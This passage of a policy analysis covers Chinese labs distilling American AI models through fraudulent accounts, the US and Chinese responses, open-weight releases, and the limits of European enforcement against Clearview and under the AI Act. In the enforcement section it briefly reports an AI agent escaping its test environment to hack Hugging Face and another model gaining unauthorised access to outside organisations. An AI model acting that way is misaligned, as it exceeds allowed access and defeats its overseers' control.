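A "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. The student still needs its own chips and training, and it won't match the teacher at everything. But its developers skip much of the costly trial and error of working out what a good answer looks like. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said this appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times.

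Developers can also use a strong model to grade the outputs of a model they are training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts many tasks, and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. DeepSeek used Claude to supply these scores, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Copying a capability from another model can take a small number of that model's answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 Chinese and English examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company that wants its model to compete across many skills needs far more examples.

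The most valuable material for copying a model is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on Claude's output and gave them a standard programming test. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Anthropic now shows customers only summaries, which makes copying less effective, but the 71.8% score suggests that a student can still learn a lot from them.

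American developers also distil models, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distil their models without permission, which their terms of use restrict.

### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories of getting access anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or roughly 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

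The laboratories mostly gained access through resellers, who run large networks of false accounts and open new ones when Anthropic bans existing ones. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns to the laboratories with high confidence, using internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

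Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
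| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says the customers whose data reached an American company this way included an operator working with data from a Russian defence agency.

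The US government made its own accusation on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

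The agencies believe the Chinese government "likely" knew, which is a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. AsiaOne reports that the government documents among them encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, but they don't estimate how much of the companies' progress came from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures don't settle this either. The number of exchanges measures how much a company took, but it is a poor guide to how much the company's model improved, especially since some of the exchanges were used to clean data or grade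 answers.

The advisory is also careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated distillation period. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's records support, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

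A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In July 2026, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On those figures, distillation cut the lead in half. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling about every four months, an extra six to nine months would multiply the American advantage in task length by roughly three to five. That would be a large effect, but the estimate comes from a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories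 accused of distillation and wants tighter controls on them. Nobody can observe how those laboratories would have done without Claude.

Independent writers tend to estimate a smaller effect from distillation. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 came mainly from a change in its reinforcement learning, and that stopping distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits vary widely. A laboratory without its own training process for a skill can gain a lot by copying a little data from the best model, but much other distillation is routine processing of data the laboratory already has.

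The best evidence may come from cases where copying gets harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that better American defences against distillation partly caused the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as others three or four times the size. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one delay at one company and relies on an anonymous source for the cause, but it fits the view that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money and that they can make progress without it.

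Anthropic also argues that people have mistaken copied capabilities for proof that Chinese companies can innovate their way around export controls. It says the controls matter even more because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Distillation does require chips, since the student model has to be trained. But if copying lets a company reach the same capability with fewer chips, each chip withheld sets the company back less.

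### How Beijing and the companies have replied

China's government has denied the accusations and defended the practice. After American officials threatened sanctions in July, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of punishing companies on "various fabricated grounds". According to the notes in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

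The denial is hard to reconcile with what Chinese researchers have published. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper shows that Alibaba staff openly distilled American models, though it doesn't prove fraud on the scale Anthropic describes.

The ministry called the September advisory groundless and without legal basis (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

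Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' use of American models, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about its delayed release.

Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique but said it was open to acting against real theft, a US official told Reuters. It made no concrete commitments. An agreement limited to fraudulent accounts might be feasible, since China has no stated interest in defending the use of stolen credit cards. A wider ban on learning from American models would require China to give up one of its cheapest ways of catching up, and it is unclear what the United States would offer in return.

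### The American response

American companies have so far done more than the American government to limit distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimated that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. The company limits access to Claude's reasoning, automatically blocks suspicious requests, and now charges for many blocked requests.

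In the deterrence inequality, banning an account barely raises the penalty S, because a new account costs little. Making Claude's answers less useful for training lowers the gain B, even for a company beyond the reach of American courts. How much this helps depends on how much data a distiller needs. If Anthropic had cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99%, about 1.5 million would still have got through. That is 300 times the number of answers in the Shanghai project, though many of them might have been of little use.

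Distillers can also move to a less careful supplier. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, its strongest generally available model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer's precautions therefore protect it only partly if others don't take them. Anthropic reportedly turned away meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens of use, though doing nothing would have been easier because distillers are paying customers. American companies that hold back lose business to those that don't, which is a smaller version of the problem countries face. The companies, however, share a government that could set a common standard.

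The American government has been slower to act. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese companies of campaigns that let them appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June a presidential memorandum told government agencies to work with companies against the practice. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for companies to sue over it, and that American companies had therefore chosen lobbying over litigation.

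A general ban on training models on another model's answers would be very hard to enforce, because anyone who receives those answers, including a legitimate customer, can use them as training data. A ban would also affect American developers. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging the government to target unlawful extraction rather than the technique itself. Fedasiuk similarly proposes sanctioning the laboratories for fraud.

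On July 21 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States might sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October, however, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Z.AI had been listed under its Chinese name, Zhipu, since January 2025 for reasons unrelated to distillation, and the listing did not stop it from gaining access to Claude.

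Washington has relied instead on technical defences and on procurement bans, which stop public bodies from buying Chinese models. A ban takes some customers away from a Chinese company but doesn't stop it from copying. The export control bills Congress was preparing in July targeted chips and chipmaking equipment. Harsher sanctions could still matter to some of the six. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it has customers around the world, so it has much more to lose than a start-up that sells mainly in China.

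### Kimi K3 and the release of open weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, claiming world-class results on several benchmarks. Because K3 is an open-weight model, its release set off a larger argument in Washington than any account bans had. Within a week, Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable, and the September advisory repeated the accusation.

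If the charge is correct, Anthropic can close Moonshot's accounts and the United States can sanction the company. Neither step would retrieve K3 from the people who have downloaded it. They can run the model without Moonshot's help or knowledge and train it further, including so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A sanction might still discourage the next release, because Moonshot needs investors, customers and computing power.

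K3 also shows how the two channels combine. The owner of a closed American model has some control over who uses it and for what. If a Chinese company distils part of the model's ability into an open model, the owner loses control over that part. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from a teacher model even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over.

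Many Americans want access to Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones, and software developers who rely on them have lobbied against restrictions. Publishing weights is legal in both countries, so most of the people involved break no rules. To prevent releases like K3, a government would need to persuade China to restrain its own companies, which gain customers and influence from the releases.

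A developer can keep a capability from spreading by not selling it. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has not made available to the general public. But the developer gives up revenue from the public, and spies could still try to steal the weights.

### How quickly a restricted capability spreads

Researchers measure the gap between closed and open models by how long an open model takes to match a closed model's performance. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, but that estimate is more than a year old and predates K3. Chhabra's July 2026 estimate of six to nine months is more recent, but it compares American models with Chinese ones and has no published method. Together, the two figures suggest a lag of months, but they differ too much to establish an exact number. Test scores can also overstate the ability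 of a follower that has trained for well-known tests, and they leave out the strongest models that companies keep to themselves.

Without an open release, a smaller actor has to wait until training becomes affordable. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls as researchers find better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months.

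To see what this implies, suppose that training a model with some restricted capability takes 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips running for 90 days. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, so the run would cost about $1.55 billion. A smaller actor with $15.5 million can afford one hundredth of that. The cost has to halve between six and seven times (2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128) before the capability comes within reach:

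| Time for the required compute to halve | Wait for an actor with 1% of the budget |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 7.8 years |

If chips also get cheaper, so that a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, the middle figure drops from 4.4 years to about 3.3. These waits may be too short, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that save a lot of compute in very large training runs and much less in small ones. An actor who can afford only small runs would then benefit less than the average suggests. Better training methods also create a problem for any treaty that limits training by FLOP, since a fixed limit permits stronger models every year.

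An open release removes most of this wait, because the actor only has to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters needs 750 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight B300s. Renting eight B300s at the November price costs about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. If an open model reaches the restricted level nine months after the closed one, the actor with $15.5 million can reach that level in nine months instead of four years, and so can someone with a few thousand dollars.

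Exploiting most restricted capabilities takes more than a model. A group that wants to make a weapon still needs materials and practical skill, and open models help less with those than with work done entirely on a computer.

### What small groups do with these models

The effect is already visible in cybercrime, which happens almost entirely on computers. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. Small criminals therefore use the same two channels as large Chinese companies.

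The developer of a closed model can search the records left by attacks on its customers and systems. Anthropic described a series of thefts in which criminals, probably linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, used Claude. In one, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and passed information to the authorities. Nobody can search records or ban accounts when someone runs an open model on a private server, so published cases probably understate how much criminals use open models.

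Penalties only weakly deter such groups, partly because many operate from countries that won't extradite them. Export controls on chips also have little effect on them, since a single rented server is enough. The difficulty of the targets still limits them. The National Cyber Security Centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Resilience, meaning defences that work whoever the attacker is, can therefore partly substitute for control in this field.

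## European law against AI companies outside Europe

Every regulator has trouble enforcing rules against foreigners, and criminals who work from countries that won't extradite them are an extreme case. Lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules about conduct abroad, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to act on those rules. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission.

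To enforce a rule against a foreign company, a regulator needs assets it can seize, staff it can reach, local customers it can order to stop buying, or a foreign court that will act for it. Foreign courts rarely help with fines. American courts enforce many foreign judgments in private disputes, but they have traditionally refused to collect another government's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

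### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its software turns each face into a string of numbers and stores it in a searchable database. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces, with links to where they appeared online.

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives biometric data special protection. It also covers companies outside the EU if their use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside it. Five regulators applied it, or the British version of it, to Clearview:

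| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 10, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Enforcement notice over images of UK residents |
| Greece | July 13, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data |
| France | October 17, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete the data |
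| France | April 13, 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for ignoring the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | May 16, 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, summarised the Italian, Greek and French decisions in *Facial recognition* (2022), *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) and a second *Facial recognition* (2023). The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers the British fine in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

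The EU fines add up to €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. CyberInsider reported in October 2025 that outside the UK the company had neither paid nor stopped processing Europeans' data. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, Clearview didn't challenge the EU decisions in court. In the Netherlands it lost the right to appeal because it never filed an objection, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photographs according to the Dutch decision, and by late 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion.

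Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it. When France fined the company, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it had no clients or premises there, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). It told the Dutch regulator that it served only agencies outside the EU. It also called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" (DailyAI's *Clearview AI fined $33m for facial recognition image scraping*, 2024), which is a separate and much stronger argument. The Dutch regulator could threaten Dutch organisations with heavy fines for using Clearview, but that does the company little harm if it has no Dutch customers to lose.

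In the deterrence inequality, S is large and p is close to zero. If the regulators had a 1% chance of collecting, €95.7 million in fines would cost Clearview less than €1 million in expectation. The Dutch regulator found that the company had knowingly carried on after the earlier sanctions, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). That makes Clearview a determined actor, though defying Europe has cost it little.

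Clearview responded differently to legal action in the United States. It once had commercial customers too, and noyb names Walmart and Bank of America among past users. It gave up that business after settling a case brought by American civil liberties campaigners, DutchNews.nl (2024) reports. An American court can seize an American company's assets, so Clearview had to take that case seriously.

### The British appeal and the pursuit of managers

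The UK is the only European country where Clearview has contested its fine. In 2023 a tribunal agreed with the company that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on October 6, 2025, for reasons given in the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

The GDPR exempts activities that fall "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview argued that its work was closely tied to its clients' policing and national security, and that regulating it would intrude on foreign states. The judges held that the exemption covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. They also held that automatically collecting and sorting people's data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. The GDPR, they held, also covers a company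 whose data processing is related to monitoring by somebody else, such as a police force that buys its searches.

Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company disputes that it monitors anyone itself, that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and that the law can cover services to foreign states. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, argues that the whole appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people.

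All of this concerns the power to make the rule. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. If the Commissioner wins there too, Britain will still have to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York.

European campaigners and regulators have therefore turned their attention to Clearview's managers, who might travel to Europe even if the company has no office there. In 2024 Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch regulator, said the regulator would investigate whether it could fine them personally. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes his view that directors are liable if they know of a violation, can stop it and don't. On October 28, 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal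 complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that executives could face jail.

A conviction would raise S for decision-makers, but only if they enter a country that would arrest them. Extradition from the United States normally requires the conduct to be a crime there too. A manager willing to give up travel to Europe could probably ignore an Austrian conviction, though most executives would find a conviction harder to ignore than a fine.

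### Companies with something to lose in Europe

Google has offices, staff and a large advertising business in Europe, so it fights European fines in court. It appealed a 2018 competition decision over its Android phone software to the EU's highest court and lost, which left it with a €4.1 billion fine (Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*).

Collecting a fine can take years even when the company is within reach of European law. Ireland's data protection regulator supervises many of the American technology companies that have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it is payable. This delay weakens the deterrent, because a company that discounts future costs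 at 8% a year and owes no interest values a fine due in eight years at little more than half of one due today. Still, these companies are spending money on lawyers because they expect to have to pay if they lose.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on companies wanting access to European customers. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom the regulator can contact.

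The European Commission's guidelines define general-purpose models as those that can generate language and were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Developers of these models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry "systemic risk". Developers of those models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

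These thresholds are low by current standards. If each H100 ran at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second, about 2,900 of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and about 29 could perform 10²³.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine a company solely for refusing to answer its questions.

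The Act took effect in stages, and the EU has postponed some of its rules:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices take effect |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can investigate and fine those developers |
| December 2027 | Rules for certain high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
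| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the postponed dates for the rules on high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring and credit decisions. European governments eased these rules for reasons of their own, much as Washington did when it licensed chip sales. The delays don't affect the duties on frontier models.

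Most large developers cooperated. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's duties, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first published list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to find their own way to prove that they comply.

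### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received them (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

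Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

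It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from testing. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model still in its laboratory. That would leave a serious gap, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

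By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and where the EU was affected. It was still gathering information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Until it can, a developer that wants to stay in Europe has a stronger reason to appear compliant than to comply.

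The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after sexually explicit manipulated images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the network (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Because X has millions of European users, the Commission can put pressure on it without an American court.

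### The Brussels effect

Supporters of EU regulation often argue that it changes products far beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company has to follow EU rules to serve European customers, and selling the same product everywhere may be cheaper than running two versions.

Whether it does depends on the costs. In a made-up example, a company earns 100 from European customers before the costs of compliance. Following the EU rules costs 10 if it does so only in Europe and 25 if it does so worldwide, mostly in lost sales and features elsewhere. Keeping a separate European version costs extra, either 30 or 5:

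| The company's choice | Profit from the choice if a separate version costs 30 | If it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant product worldwide | 75 | 75 |
| A compliant version for Europe only | 60 | 85 |
| Leave Europe | 0 | 0 |

The Brussels effect appears only in the middle column. If European customers were worth 8 instead of 100, the company would lose money whichever way it complied, so it would leave.

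This suggests the effect should be stronger for some of the AI Act's duties than for others. A developer won't want to train a frontier model twice, so rules about training data or pre-release testing tend to affect the single model that everyone uses. But developers can easily change a chatbot's features by country, because they can see roughly where each user is.

The best evidence that companies apply EU rules worldwide comes from outside AI. Microsoft extended the main GDPR privacy rights to its customers worldwide in 2018, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C charging in every country after the EU required it. For frontier models, American companies' signatures on the EU code of practice are weaker evidence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety policies before the code existed. They might have done some of what they now do to comply with the code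 anyway.

Companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could handle images as well as text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple launched its AI features for European iPhones months after their American release and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules. Both companies left their products elsewhere unchanged, but they stayed in the European market, which was worth far more to them than the features they held back.

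### Moving headquarters

An AI company can't escape the AI Act by moving abroad if it keeps its European customers, because the Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based. Critics of regulation often warn that AI companies will move to countries with looser rules, but moving is a better way to avoid rules that depend on where a company is based, as many American and Chinese rules do.

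Chinese founders built Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, in China. In 2025 they moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of the Chinese staff. The move made it easier to deal with American investors and suppliers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more.

China still claimed authority over Manus after the company left the country. In January 2026 its commerce ministry announced a review of whether the company's acquisition complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Press reports in March said the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw it.

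China had leverage over Manus that European regulators lack over Clearview. Manus's founders were Chinese citizens who still travelled to China, and engineers had developed its early technology there. A company can change its registered address in weeks, but the move doesn't change its staff's citizenship or family ties. These ties give home governments an advantage over foreign ones, and relocation helps founders least when their home country is willing to detain them.

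### Actors who do not need the market

If an AI company has no assets or staff in Europe, the most European regulators can do is shut it out of their market. Losing access to 450 million Europeans would be a severe penalty for an ordinary software business. It might not deter a company that believed it was a year away from superintelligence, since European revenue would look small compared with what the company expected to gain. Such a company could also keep its strongest model for internal use and go on selling older ones in Europe.

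An agreement between governments to enforce each other's fines could close part of this gap. Clearview's assets are in the United States, so the Dutch and French regulators could collect their fines if American courts enforced them. The US government has shown no interest in such an agreement, and the Trump administration has attacked European fines on American technology companies as unfair. The Council of Europe's convention on AI doesn't help, because it leaves each country to enforce the rules itself.

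Mutual enforcement would also work only against companies whose own governments are willing to see them punished. A state laboratory, or a developer that sells only to its own government, has no European sales to lose, and its home courts would not collect a foreign fine from it. Publishing a model's weights creates a similar problem, because Europeans can keep using the model after its developer has left the European market. The AI Act also exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those of EU members.

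## What earlier arms treaties did to states set on breaking them

European market rules cannot constrain another state's laboratories; only an agreement between governments can. Most of governments' experience with such agreements comes from weapons treaties. Determined states broke both the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has them. Comparing the two gives some idea of what inspection achieves.

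### A treaty without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but nobody checks whether they comply. A member that suspects another of breaking the promise can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention required little further change from the United States. The Soviet Union still had a programme to give up, but it helped to draft the convention and then expanded that programme. From about 1973 the Soviet government built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, alongside the military's existing laboratories. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed around 60,000 people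 at its peak. Engineers designed one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, to make some 300 tonnes of weaponised anthrax in ten months if war came.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government raised suspicions in 1980 but had no right to visit, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. An American team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson did not get into the city until 1992. It found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and that farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

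By then defectors had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the work had continued in breach of the convention. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit, but they never got into the military laboratories.

In the deterrence inequality, p was close to zero for almost two decades, and detection alone didn't raise it much. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments complained privately because they didn't want to spoil their other business with Moscow.

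Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this, inspections in both countries might have removed one reason for the programme, as in the assurance game. The assumption may equally have been an excuse. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger military and commercial secrets and still miss cheats.

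*Our WMD treaties are working* counts the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that have curbed the spread and use of weapons of mass destruction. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons, but that is a poor measure of the ban's success because its biggest violator also denied breaking it.

### A treaty with inspectors

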